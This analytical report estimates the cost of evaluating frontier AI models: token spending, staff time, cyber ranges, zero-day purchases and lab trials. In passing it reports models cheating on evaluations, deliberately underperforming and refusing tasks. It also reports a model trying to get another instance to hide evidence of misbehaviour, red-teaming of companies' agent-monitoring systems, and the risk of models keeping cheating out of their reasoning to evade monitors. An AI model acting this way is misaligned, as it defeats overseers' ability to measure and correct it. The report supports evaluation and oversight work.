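If all runs use the same settings, the average cost of a success equals the average cost of a run divided by the success rate. One of Irregular's challenges involved a cryptographic scheme that its designers had used incorrectly. A leading model solved it in 1.7% of runs at $3.81 a run, so each success cost $224. Another challenge required the model to move through a network and exploit a recently published flaw. The model succeeded in 4.16% of runs at about $40 a run, so each success cost $965. Many criminals could afford either amount, so a success rate of 2% or 4% is less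 reassuring than it looks.

The measure is useful for assessing attackers who can try many targets, or one target many times, but less useful for an operation in which the first failed attempt would alert the defenders. It also assumes that an attacker pays the same as the evaluator, though a skilled group might have better tools and an unskilled group worse ones.

If a model's true success rate is 1.7%, five runs have only an 8% chance of producing a success. For a 95% chance, an evaluator would need about 175 runs, which would cost around $670 for that one challenge. Therefore, when evaluators report that a model failed, Irregular wants them to say how much they spent before they gave up.

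An invented example shows how cost per success changes with the token budget. An evaluator runs a model 100 times on one task, and tokens cost $1 per million. Two runs solve the task after 5 million tokens, 18 more after 10 million, another ten after 20 million and three more after 50 million. Each run stops when it solves the task or reaches the token budget.

| Token limit per run (invented example) | Solved runs | Total cost | Cost per success |
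|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2 | $500 | $250 |
| 10 million | 20 | $990 | $50 |
| 20 million | 30 | $1,790 | $60 |
| 50 million | 33 | $3,890 | $118 |

At the lowest token limit, only two runs succeed, and the evaluator also pays for 98 that were stopped before they could finish, so the cost per success is high. Raising the limit to 10 million tokens lets many of those runs succeed, and the cost per success falls. Beyond that, most of the runs still going have made a fatal mistake or are following a hopeless idea. They use tokens until they reach the limit, and the cost per success rises again because there are few late successes. AISI and Irregular found this fall and rise in their real data on difficult tasks.

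AISI suggests that evaluators look for the lowest point of the curve, where they can measure capability without overspending. This works well for estimating what an attack would cost someone who chooses the limit sensibly, but less well for finding out whether a model can do something at all. In the invented example, the cheapest limit misses 13 of the 33 successes. No run solved 8% of AISI's tasks within 10 million tokens, so a limit of 10 million would have given no cost per success for those tasks. An evaluator looking for new dangers therefore has to pay for some runs with limits above the cheapest one.

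### How token use grows with task length

AISI's July study also compared the number of tokens an agent needs with the time a skilled human would take. The data cover 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of AISI's cyber tasks. For each task, AISI took the fewest tokens that any agent had used to solve it, so that wasteful runs would not distort the comparison. The relationship is a power law:

**tokens needed = *c* × (human time)^α, with α between about 0.7 and 1.0**

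Here *c* is a constant. With an exponent of 1.0, a task that takes a human twice as long needs twice as many tokens, and with 0.7 it needs about 1.6 times as many. Individual tasks vary widely around the trend. AISI has tested the trend only in software and cybersecurity. Better models may also need fewer tokens for the same work.

AISI illustrates the law with round numbers: thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour and billions for a week. Those numbers rise faster than the formula allows. An hour is 60 times as long as a minute, so even an exponent of 1.0 would give only a 60-fold increase in tokens, but going from thousands to millions suggests an increase closer to a thousandfold. The round numbers may describe typical runs, which waste more tokens on long tasks, while the formula comes from the most token-efficient runs. For week-long tasks, the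 difference changes the estimate by more than a factor of ten, so planners should treat it as real uncertainty.

The law explains why a fixed token budget lowers results most on long tasks, because the model has enough tokens for a full attempt at short tasks but runs out on long ones. Many of the failures on longer tasks must have had other causes, though, because AISI's frontier estimate rose only sevenfold, from 2 hours to 14, with 20 times as many tokens. If the budget were the only limit, the estimate would have risen at least 20-fold.

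If time horizons keep doubling, evaluators will need longer tasks to find a model's limits, and those tasks will need more tokens. The table shows how much the token requirement would grow each year. The first row uses the 4.7-month doubling time, and the second assumes a trend 60% steeper, which doubles every 2.9 months.

| Doubling time of the horizon | Yearly growth in tokens, exponent 0.7 | Yearly growth in tokens, exponent 1.0 |
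|---|---|---|
| 4.7 months | 3.5-fold | 5.9-fold |
| 2.9 months | 7.3-fold | 17-fold |

Some tests have already gone well beyond 100 million tokens. In MirrorCode, a test from the research group Epoch AI, a model rebuilds an existing program from scratch. According to AISI, a recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress that earlier models could not on work that would take a human engineer weeks. At the 85 cents per million tokens that the Opus range runs cost, that many would cost $850. A hypothetical test with 20 such programs and five billion-token runs at each would cost $85,000 for one model, about 13 times the estimate for AISI's whole cyber protocol.

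### Two price trends that point in opposite directions

Whether an evaluator can afford that many tokens depends on their price, and there are credible estimates both that AI is getting much cheaper and that it is getting much more expensive.

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, published by Epoch AI in September 2026, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Earlier estimates varied far more. In a 2025 talk, *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Cottier gave a range from ninefold to 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score.

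Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) measured both trends in *The Price of Progress*. They combined archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with Epoch AI's records of how many tokens each model used on three benchmarks, then estimated how the cost of a given score changed among the models that offered the best value.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall in the cost of a given score | 90% confidence interval |
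|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 |

The software test looks most like an agent evaluation, but it has the weakest data, and its interval includes no fall in prices at all. The cost of reaching high scores also fell faster than the cost of reaching low ones. On GPQA-Diamond, it fell 31-fold a year for the top range of scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest.

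Over the same period, the price of running whichever model held the record rose between threefold and 18-fold a year. Both trends can hold at once. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, inference becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much of it, so the best model costs ten times as much to run as its predecessor. Across all models, not only the record holders, they found that the cost of running a benchmark had stayed flat or risen.

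The range of 3 to 18 is imprecise as a forecast because each benchmark had only five to seven record-setting models in the sample. The period also covers the arrival of reasoning models, so some of the increase may have been a single jump. Even so, this is the only one of the two trends that describes the newest model at its release.

In AISI's comparison of open and closed models, DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on narrow cyber tasks as Opus 4.5, which had come out five months earlier. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro 28 cents, a 45-fold difference. A run on the cyber range cost an estimated $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek. But DeepSeek did worse on the range than a weaker Claude model from seven months before, so its cheaper run completed less of the attack. Opus 4.6, the more capable successor to Opus 4.5, cost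 the same per range run. Another open model, GLM-5.2, was closer to the frontier than DeepSeek and cost $46 per run. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but what an evaluator pays for an open model depends on who hosts it.

### The dispute over hourly costs

A related argument concerns what an AI agent costs relative to a human doing the same work. In December 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord asked, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, whether the growth in METR's time horizons came partly from spending more and more on each task. This could not be determined directly from METR's data. METR often keeps a model running well after it has stopped improving, to be sure of finding its best performance, so the total spent can be many times what the result required.

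Ord used a METR chart that shows how each model's horizon grows with the amount spent per task. For every point on a curve, he divided the spending by the horizon to get an hourly rate. He calls the lowest rate on the curve the sweet spot. He also marked a saturation point, where a 10% increase in spending lengthens the horizon by only 1%.

OpenAI's o3 cost $40 an hour at its sweet spot and $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour for 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour for two-hour tasks, the same hourly rate as a human software engineer. Models with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour, both at the sweet spot and at saturation. Ord saw this as moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially and that the best performance would be impractically expensive when it first appeared. He warned that the OpenAI prices in the chart were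 estimates based on an older model and might be several times too high.

A published reply, using METR's records of individual runs, argues that dividing Ord's spending figure by the horizon makes ordinary tasks look expensive. That figure, on his horizontal axis, is the most a model may spend on any task. To reach its full horizon, a model needs a limit high enough for its most expensive successes, which come on tasks much longer than the horizon. When GPT-5 solved tasks of one to two hours, its median cost was $1.29, but Ord's method requires a limit of more than $10 to reach a horizon in that range. Measured by the cost of successful runs, recent frontier models do tasks near their 50% horizon for roughly 3% of what a human would charge, and the proportion has not risen as horizons have grown.

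The reply also has a weakness, because its central figures leave out failures and, at any given length, models may succeed mostly on the tasks that are cheap for them. Including failures raises the ratio for several reasoning models but doesn't produce an upward trend. On the narrow question of whether AI is becoming more expensive relative to human labour, the run-by-run data are still better evidence than the chart Ord had to work with.

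For an evaluator's budget, though, the two sides are closer than they look. A company that uses an agent can set a low limit and accept that some tasks will fail. An evaluator has to let failing runs continue, because a failure at a low limit proves little, so its bill depends on the limit much as Ord's calculation does. If the ratio of model cost to human cost stays the same, tasks that are six times longer also cost six times as much per run. At Ord's rate of $120 an hour, a human expert's 20 hours on The Last Ones would cost $2,400. An $85 attempt is 3.5% of that, though the Opus models did not finish the attack.

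### What it costs to keep testing the newest model

An evaluator who always tests the newest models pays the frontier price, whatever happens to the cost of last year's performance. For each year, the cost of a run at the limit of what models can do changes as follows:

**growth in cost per run = growth in tokens needed × change in the newest model's price per token**

If the price per token at the frontier stays flat, as it did between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, cost grows as fast as token use. With horizons doubling every 4.7 months, the counterpart of a range run that costs $85 now would cost $290 to $500 a year later. With the steeper trend, it would cost $620 to $1,440. Across both trends, ten attempts would cost $2,900 to $14,400 per range. These figures imply annual growth of 3.5-fold to 17-fold, close to the threefold to 18-fold that Gundlach and colleagues found. The agreement is partly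 luck, since their benchmarks are not cyber tests and their records end in November 2025. If the newest model's price per token fell by half each year, the projected costs would also halve.

Falling prices still make part of the work cheaper. Repeating last year's test on a new open model can cost a small fraction of what it did originally, as DeepSeek's $1.19 run shows. Evaluators can also use cheaper models to grade answers. Newer models tend to need fewer tokens for tasks that older models could already solve. McFadyen and colleagues found such savings on four of six benchmarks, with the largest on AISI's cyber tasks. But most of the improvement between generations came from solving harder tasks and solving them more consistently, and evaluators have to spend more on those tasks.

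Falling prices most benefit people who use a capability after someone else has discovered it. If prices fall 13-fold a year, an attack that costs $965 per success would cost about $74 a year later. Cottier uses this to argue for expensive evaluations. He says that testing frontier models thoroughly might cost millions of dollars a year, but that an evaluator who doesn't pay will find out what the models can do only when the same abilities are cheap and widely available. His estimate covers evaluation in general and he doesn't break it down, so it is little help in estimating the cost of evaluating a single model.

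Evaluators can limit the increase, for example by ending tests early. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes free software that stops repeating a task, or a whole group of tasks, once the estimate of the model's success rate is precise or has stopped changing. On public benchmarks, it cut the planned runs by 57% to 97% without affecting the scores. The saving would be smaller for an evaluator who had planned only five runs per task. Stopping early is also risky when successes are rare, because a single success may be the finding that matters. The software prompts for more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%, but Irregular's cryptography challenge, with a success rate of 1.7%, would be just above that threshold.

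A larger saving would come from predicting a model's performance at 100 million tokens from runs of 5 or 10 million. AISI is working on this but lists it as an open question. It is also trying to define a "minimum informative budget" for its tests, the point at which more tokens no longer let a model complete more tasks. For now an evaluator can find that point only by paying for runs beyond it. An agency that sets its budget before a model arrives therefore has to hold some money back in case the model is still improving at the planned token limit.

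## Staff time and calendar time for one evaluation

Evaluators publish token counts far more often than staff hours, so any estimate of person-weeks, the second term of the formula, has to rely on descriptions of procedure, one dated log and a few stated headcounts.

### METR's procedure and how long it takes

METR typically needs at least one to two weeks to produce a time-horizon estimate. The roughly 1,000 runs behind it could in theory be done in about a day, but METR spends most of the time preparing the runs, repeating some of them and checking the results.

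For a model with downloadable weights, staff first have to find a hosting company that runs it correctly and keeps no copy of METR's private tasks. Just choosing a scaffold can take many runs. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it compared its standard scaffold with OpenAI's Codex scaffold and a simple one that condenses long histories. The model seemed to do worse with both alternatives. Its estimated time horizon was under an hour with Codex, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes with the standard scaffold. The comparison was rough because infrastructure problems kept METR from using the same tasks for all three.

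After the runs, staff check whether the model had enough tokens. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a limit of 32 million tokens per attempt, the highest METR had used until then, and its performance improved only modestly beyond 5 million. Staff also check whether failures were the model's fault. METR read many failed runs by an earlier version of the model and found seven tasks that were broken or unclear. Excluding them raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes. Staff also check for cheating, which takes several reviewers.

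METR doesn't say how many people work on a time-horizon measurement. Three is a sensible minimum, because someone has to keep the infrastructure running and at least two people have to review flagged runs. If three to five people work full time for one to two weeks, the measurement takes 3 to 10 person-weeks. That range is an assumption, and the true figure could be higher because METR qualifies its own estimate with "at least".

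Staff time also limits which models METR covers. In May 2026, METR had not published a time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. METR says its capacity is limited and that it publishes only estimates it is confident in.

### A two-week evaluation by date

METR's log of its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation shows that waiting took up much of the calendar time. METR got access to an early version of the model on 4 November 2025. The next day it sent OpenAI questions about the model's training and use, and it received answers to the most critical ones on 10 November. A newer version had arrived on 7 November, and OpenAI confirmed on 11 November that it was the final one. On 12 November, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected that version and that METR should ideally rerun the evaluations.

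METR produced all its main results after that warning. It sent OpenAI a preliminary draft on 14 November and published on 19 November. Repeating the main runs therefore took a week at most and perhaps only two days, which fits METR's estimate that the runs take about a day. The staff could work this fast because they had already debugged their setup on the earlier versions. A late bug like this one can double the inference bill while adding only a few days of labour.

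Besides the time-horizon runs, METR had the model make ten attempts in total at two software projects that would each take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours. One was a program that tells the user when and where to stargaze. People scored the attempts by hand, and all ten failed. METR also examined 81 transcripts (logs of everything the model wrote and did in a run) for signs that the model was underperforming on purpose. It used an AI monitor on 51 of them, and staff read the other 30.

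### Three other cases

METR (2026) had API access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days. It wanted to know whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the model was in development. METR used five tasks instead of its usual suite of more than a hundred. One was a constrained version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments. METR called the evaluation preliminary. Anthropic could review and edit METR's draft, and METR signed off on the final text.

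The change to a few hard tasks probably shifts effort from running evaluations to interpreting the results. METR says its standard suite gives unreliable measurements above 16 hours, so evaluators can no longer place a strong model on the scale simply by running the tasks and fitting a curve. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's evidence on public models and lists eleven contributors. The post covers several models and also explains how METR estimates the difficulty of its tasks, so the list doesn't give a headcount per model, but the work clearly took more than two people.

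The joint British and American evaluation of OpenAI's o1 is the best public record of a multi-domain evaluation by governments. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), now CAISI and the AI Security Institute, tested the model's abilities in cybersecurity, biology and software development. Staff ran practice tasks, read the results, fixed what they could and ran the full set. Some faults remained, so they went back to the practice tasks and ran the full set again. The early version of o1 had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, so staff had to adapt their prompts and add ways for the agent to recover from errors.

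An evaluator who follows this procedure should budget for two full passes, plus the runs for any comparison models. On Cybench, a set of 40 public hacking challenges, the American institute gave o1 and four older models ten attempts at each task. The final results included 2,000 attempts, only 400 of them by o1. An evaluator can reuse the older models' results next time if the scaffold and tasks stay the same.

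The two institutes spent "significantly less" on each model's attempts than it would have cost to pay a person to do the tasks, and they warned that their results might therefore understate what the models could do. They don't give a dollar figure. They limited each Cybench attempt to 100 messages, and o1 was still solving additional tasks late in its attempts, when the other models had mostly levelled off.

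Cyber specialists from the American institute, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency then read transcripts and judged how realistic the tasks were and where the models were strong or weak. The institutes don't say how many transcripts the specialists read. Reading one per task and model would mean 200 transcripts. At 20 minutes each, that would take 67 hours, or nearly two person-weeks of expensive specialist time. Even so, the British institute said time constraints kept it from estimating the ceiling of o1's abilities. It had tried only one type of agent and wanted to do more manual probing.

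Google paid outside groups to test Gemini 2.5 Pro for autonomy, cyber misuse, societal risks and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the groups had black-box access for "a number of weeks". Google's own specialists were available throughout to understand the testers' methods and findings, and their labour never appears in an evaluator's accounts. The groups tested an early version of the model, not the one Google released. Early access gives testers more time, but someone then has to check whether the results still hold for the final model.

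### The few stated headcounts

METR's *Updates* give both a headcount and a duration for two exercises. In the first, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. In the second, two people, one from METR and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research, spent three weeks on OpenAI's equivalent. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. If the people worked full time, the first exercise took three person-weeks and the second took six.

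These tests covered safeguards inside companies. Attacking the safeguards that stop the public from misusing a model may take more or fewer people, but the figures are a reasonable starting point for a small team of specialists attacking one system.

| Work | Stated time | Stated staff | Person-weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming Anthropic's agent monitoring | 3 weeks | 1 | 3 |
| Red-teaming OpenAI's agent monitoring | 3 weeks | 2 | 6 |
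| METR time-horizon measurement | at least 1–2 weeks | none | 3–10 (assumed) |
| METR on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 weeks | none | 6–10 (assumed) |
| METR on Claude Opus 5.5 | 10 business days' access | none | 6–10 (assumed) |
| US and UK institutes on o1 | "limited period" | none | 24–96 (assumed) |

The METR rows are based on an assumed team of three to five people. The o1 row is based on the assumption that each institute had two to four people working on each of the three domains for two to four weeks. A single institute would need half the row's total, or 12 to 48 person-weeks. Analysis and writing after access ends could raise any of the assumed figures.

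### Reading transcripts and judging cheating

An agent evaluation can produce more text than staff can read in full. In a case study of its own cyber tests, UK AISI examined 6,390 transcripts from nine models, an average of 710 per model. Many were longer than 10,000 words, which would take 40 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. If all 710 were that long, one person would need about 12 working weeks to read them.

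The institute's staff read a sample of failed attempts, noted anything odd, and used software to measure how common each oddity was. One model refused to attempt the task in at least 30% of its runs. It mostly refused through the tool for submitting answers, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The success rate alone would have made these refusals look like a lack of ability. Other models gave up partway and wrote long farewell messages.

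METR searches for cheating in a similar way. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a monitor based on GPT-5 screened 385 runs and flagged 27, and human reviewers confirmed 14 as cheating. Assuming 40 minutes per transcript again, one person could read the flagged runs in 18 hours, compared with 257 hours for all 385. Having three reviewers read each flagged run would bring the total to 54 hours, still only about a fifth of the 257.

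The reviewers' decision to mark those 14 runs as failures cut the estimated time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes. For GPT-5.6 Sol, seven months later, the same decision made the more than twentyfold difference described earlier. More reading would not have settled how to count attempts that METR had already identified as cheating. Discarding them left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR thinks that the prompts in the scaffold and the exact wording of the tasks can also affect how often a model cheats. An evaluator who wanted a firm number might therefore have to rewrite instructions and run the affected tasks again, which would take more staff time and tokens.

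### Whether AI is cutting review time

The monitor cut the number of transcripts to read 14-fold, which is the best evidence that AI saves evaluators time. It caught 95% of the cheating that METR had previously found in other models. About half of its flags for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max were false alarms, but there were only 27 flags to check, so this added little work. A similar monitor for deliberate underperformance did less well. It caught 79% of artificial examples in an earlier test, and all seven runs it flagged for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max were false alarms.

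It is much less clear whether AI assistance has reduced total staff hours, and none of these accounts compares hours before and after it. Without a monitor, METR would probably have read a sample of runs, as the British institute did, so part of the benefit is that more runs get checked. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes AI review of GPT-5's reasoning as a methodological advance that detected many cases of cheating. Human reviewers then have to judge each detected case.

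Evaluators' impressions of how much time AI saves them are probably weak evidence. In a trial that METR describes in the same progress report, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use early-2025 AI tools, though they believed the tools had made them faster. Today's models are far more capable, and the result may well be different now. An agency should still measure review hours before it cuts staff because it expects AI to save time.

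Automated review also becomes riskier as models learn to hide what they do. In some of the incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another instance of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR also saw the model reason about the evaluation environment. If a model learns to keep its cheating out of its written reasoning, a monitor that relies on that reasoning could miss it, and human reviewers would then have to check runs that no software had flagged.

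### Short windows and shared endpoints

In July 2026, some testers told Axios they were getting days instead of weeks with a model before its release. The article, *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, also describes researchers sharing a single rate-limited endpoint (the address where an evaluator's software sends its requests) with other testers, so they soon reach the usage cap and can't finish large tests in time.

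A hypothetical evaluator plans 1,000 runs that average 10 million tokens each, or 10 billion tokens in total. If the endpoint handles 2 million tokens a minute, the runs take about three and a half days. If the evaluator shares the endpoint equally with two other testers, the runs take more than ten days. With a one-week window, it would then have to drop a third of the runs, and more if any had to be restarted. The evaluator can't fix this by spending more, because the developer decides how much capacity to provide.

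More staff can only partly make up for a short window, because they have to choose a scaffold before the full runs and finish the runs before reviewing them. The o1 procedure has two full passes with repairs in between. If each pass took a day, a five-day window would leave three days for setup, repairs, review and writing. The evaluator would then be likely to skip the second pass or the manual probing, which would lower the cost but make the evaluation less thorough.

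Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators get short windows and limited access because developers grant access voluntarily, so evaluators have to stay on good terms with them. An agency with a legal right to test could set a minimum window and a minimum rate of tokens, but it would then need enough staff to use them. Because developers choose their own release dates, the agency would need two teams if two models arrived in the same fortnight, even if the yearly workload would keep only one busy.

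### Whether labour or inference costs more

The comparison below uses the hypothetical rate of $5,000 per person-week from earlier. A higher rate would raise labour's share in every row.

| Depth | Person-weeks (assumed) | Labour | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark pass | 1 | $5,000 | $1,100–$5,000 |
| One domain with agent tasks | 3–10 | $15,000–$50,000 | $10,000–$20,000 |
| Four domains, two with agent tasks | 16–64 | $80,000–$320,000 | $20,000–$40,000 |

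For a benchmark pass, labour and inference cost similar amounts. The inference figures are the bills for running GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 once through the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. One person-week of labour allows about four hours to set up each of its nine benchmarks. Repeating every test eight times would raise the inference cost to between $8,800 and $40,000 with hardly any extra labour, so inference would make up most of the total. If the pass uses only a short question set that costs tens of dollars to run, labour makes up most of the total.

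In the second row, 1,000 runs cost $10,000 at $10 each, the average AISI paid for its narrow cyber tasks. A full second pass raises that to $20,000. Labour probably costs more than the runs, but a model with expensive tokens could reverse that. Developers supply METR's tokens, so labour is nearly all of METR's marginal cost.

Labour makes up most of the cost of a multi-domain evaluation. The last row assumes agent tests for cyberattack and loss of control, and question sets for biology and chemistry, which add little to the inference cost. With three people working on each domain for three weeks, the evaluation takes 36 person-weeks and costs $180,000 in labour, 4.5 times the $40,000 for two full passes of inference. Expert red-teaming and uplift studies would widen the gap because they consist almost entirely of people's time. The same is true of a company assessment that relies mainly on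 document review.

Inference may soon cost more than labour, however. If evaluators keep lengthening their tasks to match the models, the cost of a frontier run could grow between 3.5-fold and 17-fold a year. If staff time stayed the same, $40,000 of inference would overtake $180,000 of labour in about 14 months at the slower rate and about six months at the faster one. Staff time would probably rise too, because longer runs produce longer transcripts and make it harder to decide what counts as a success.

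## The cost of building and replacing the tests

The comparison of labour with inference assumed that the evaluator already had tests to run. Before the first model can be tested, someone has to write the tasks, confirm that a person can solve them, time that person and build a secure environment for the runs. These costs belong in the price per model because evaluators have to replace the tests as models improve. A suite is saturated when the best models solve nearly all of its tasks. It then no longer shows the limits of a model's abilities, so evaluators need a harder one.

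### Timing people on the tasks

METR's time horizons depend on human baselines, which are timed attempts by skilled people at the tasks the models get. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used more than 800 baselines, totalling 2,529 hours. METR employees made 249 of them, on tasks that take less than a minute. Outside contractors made the other 558, on two harder suites, and these took nearly all the hours. The contractors attempted 97 tasks from HCAST, which cover software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning and take from a minute to 30 hours. They also attempted seven machine learning research problems from RE-Bench, of eight hours each.

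The contractors' attempts averaged about four and a half hours, and only 286 of the 558 succeeded, so METR paid for almost nine hours of work per success. The paper's appendix gives a slightly different count, with the same 286 successes from about 460 attempts at HCAST alone.

Kwa and colleagues say contractors earned bonuses for succeeding and for beating other contractors' times, but don't give an hourly rate. The Decoder reports that METR assumed $150 an hour for skilled work in its later study of the NanoGPT Speedrun. At that rate, 2,529 hours of work would cost about $380,000, or roughly $1,300 per successful attempt. Staff to recruit contractors and check the screen recordings for cheating would cost extra.

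METR included very few tasks in which a single mistake is fatal, partly to save money on baselines. Its payment scheme also gave contractors a reason to abandon hard tasks early for ones where they expected to earn more, and success rates on the longer tasks were often below 50%. Completion times also depend on who does the tasks. On problems in METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers.

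Measurements of how long people take are scarcest for the long tasks that matter most for new models. METR (2026) enlarged its suite in January and now has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but it has measured human times for only five and estimates the rest. If the other 26 took 12 hours each and half of all attempts succeeded, getting one success per task would take 624 hours and cost about $94,000. A government agency could afford that, but finding experts who are free to spend a day and a half on one task may be harder.

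Question sets can also be expensive. METR (2026) puts the cost of the Virology Capabilities Test at an estimated $400,000 and that of LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark, at $2.9 million.

### What Britain paid for cyber tests

British procurement notices give the best official prices for building tests. Contracts Finder (2025), a government register of contracts, lists £590,500 for simulated networks that resemble critical national infrastructure. The supplier, Hack The Box, had to deliver the networks, the tasks, a working solution to each task, an automatic grader and human baselines. The notice doesn't give the number of networks, so this is the price of the whole programme of work, not of a single network.

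Contracts Finder (2025) also lists a larger contract for ranges that imitate company networks and one for capture-the-flag tests, the simpler kind with a hidden flag. An earlier notice on Find a Tender, another government register, covers cyber tests for the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute.

| Work | Value | Contract period |
|---|---|---|
| Structured cyber evaluations | £406,100 | 2023 |
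| Capture-the-flag tests | £545,000 | December 2024 to September 2025 |
| Ranges for critical infrastructure | £590,500 | January to June 2025 |
| Ranges for company networks | £999,600 | March to April 2025 |
| **Total** | **£2,541,200** | |

At an assumed $1.30 to the pound, the total is about $3.3 million. The infrastructure contract accounts for about $770,000 of that. A 100-million-token range run with Claude Opus costs $85, so the same money would pay for about 9,000 runs.

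Larger contracts exist, but they mix test-building with other work. Find a Tender lists £5 million for the British institute's outside research and evaluations. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*, the European Union's AI Office planned a €9.08 million tender in six lots. Five lots each cover a type of risk, such as cyber offence or loss of control, and include new evaluation tools, workshops and continuing risk monitoring. The sixth is for software to run agent evaluations.

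Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained why the institute needed ranges and why they are hard to build. Public capture-the-flag challenges come with a free human baseline, because hundreds of people may have competed on them, but the solutions are usually online. The challenges also tend to run on a few Linux machines that can all connect to each other. A realistic range needs several operating systems, firewalls between parts of the network, false trails, and monitoring that can detect the attacker. The institute therefore runs its ranges as virtual machines on dedicated servers. Few people have the skills to build such a network, and most of them already work on defending real networks.

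Automation may lower the cost of building tests. *RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that combine known software flaws into multi-step attacks. The agents first attacked single vulnerable systems to learn what each flaw requires and what access it gives. The software then rejected 92% of 23,789 proposed combinations as unworkable and built the other 1,840 as test ranges. An agent attempted the full attack on each range, and 1,148 ranges passed. Building a range and testing it for the first time took 16.2 minutes on average, so the batch needed about 500 machine-hours. In an audit of 150 accepted ranges, 97% preserved the original flaw's behaviour.

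These ranges are much simpler than the ones Britain commissioned. The 1,148 ranges contain only 287 distinct attacks, each set in four different networks. Every attack passes through three vulnerable machines, while the institute's range The Last Ones has 32 steps. The flaws are also public, so they may have appeared in a model's training data. When Jiang and colleagues tested frontier agents, between 53% and 75.5% of the runs that got past the first machine completed the attack, which leaves limited room to measure better models. The method also accepts a range only if DeepSeek V4-Pro can complete it when given the attack instructions. This kind of automation can supply plenty of easy and medium tests, but evaluators still need experts for the hardest ones.

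### Paying for unpublished vulnerabilities

A harder cyber test could use unpublished flaws, which the model would have to discover itself. In July 2026 Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that his company had been asked for such a test, a "hard mode" version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark. To build it responsibly, he said, his team would have to buy information about zero-days, flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Information about one zero-day can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the Russian and North Korean governments are among the bidders.

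A test with 20 such flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, excluding the environments built around them. On the same basis, a test with 40 flaws, the number of challenges in Cybench, would cost $2 million to $4 million. Each flaw also loses its value as a test once the software's maker fixes and publishes it. An evaluator who reports a flaw therefore has to buy a replacement, but keeping it secret to preserve the test leaves the software's users exposed.

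Running the test can also reveal the flaw, because the model's messages pass through the developer's servers. The British infrastructure contract addressed a milder version of this problem by barring the supplier from entering task details into any model with logging. An outside evaluator testing a model through an API would need the developer to agree to a similar restriction.

One AI company told Canal that its model could find new flaws on the open internet instead. That would save the purchase price, but the test would contain only problems that a current model can already solve. It could show whether other models can solve them too, but it would be a poor way to find the limits of the next model.

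### Trials with human participants

Laboratory trials are among the most expensive tests with a published price. In 2025 METR and Active Site recruited 153 novices and gave them eight weeks of laboratory tasks related to reconstructing a virus. Some could use AI models, and the rest had only the internet. The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, and took four people more than a year to run. At the hypothetical rate of $5,000 per person-week, those four people's time would be worth about $950,000, which is half of the $1.9 million if that total includes salaries.

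The models seemed to help with individual steps but made no significant difference to whether novices completed the three core tasks. Developers launched four new frontier models while the trial was running. METR concludes that a trial for every release is infeasible and proposes about two a year to check whether the cheaper benchmarks still measure the danger accurately. At the price of the first trial, two would cost $3.8 million a year, though an experienced team might work faster. METR considers finding skilled staff, especially people who can organize such a large study, a bigger obstacle than money.

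Most of the cost is fixed, so according to METR, adding another model is simple once the participants are there. But an evaluator who wants a separate result for each model has to divide the participants among them. Splitting 153 people into four groups instead of two leaves about 38 in each and raises the uncertainty in any comparison between two groups by about 40%. Since the original trial found no significant effect, a comparison between smaller groups could easily miss a real effect.

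Online trials need no laboratory, but they measure performance on computer-based tasks rather than practical laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI models outperformed novices with only the internet, and even experts, on such tasks relevant to biosecurity. The British institute's protocol-writing study also found a large benefit. An agency that relied only on studies like these might conclude that models give novices far more practical help than the laboratory trial found. Trials with experts, who may be the more dangerous users, would be even harder to run, because expert teams are difficult to recruit and new research has no established protocol to score it against.

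### Secure places to run the tests

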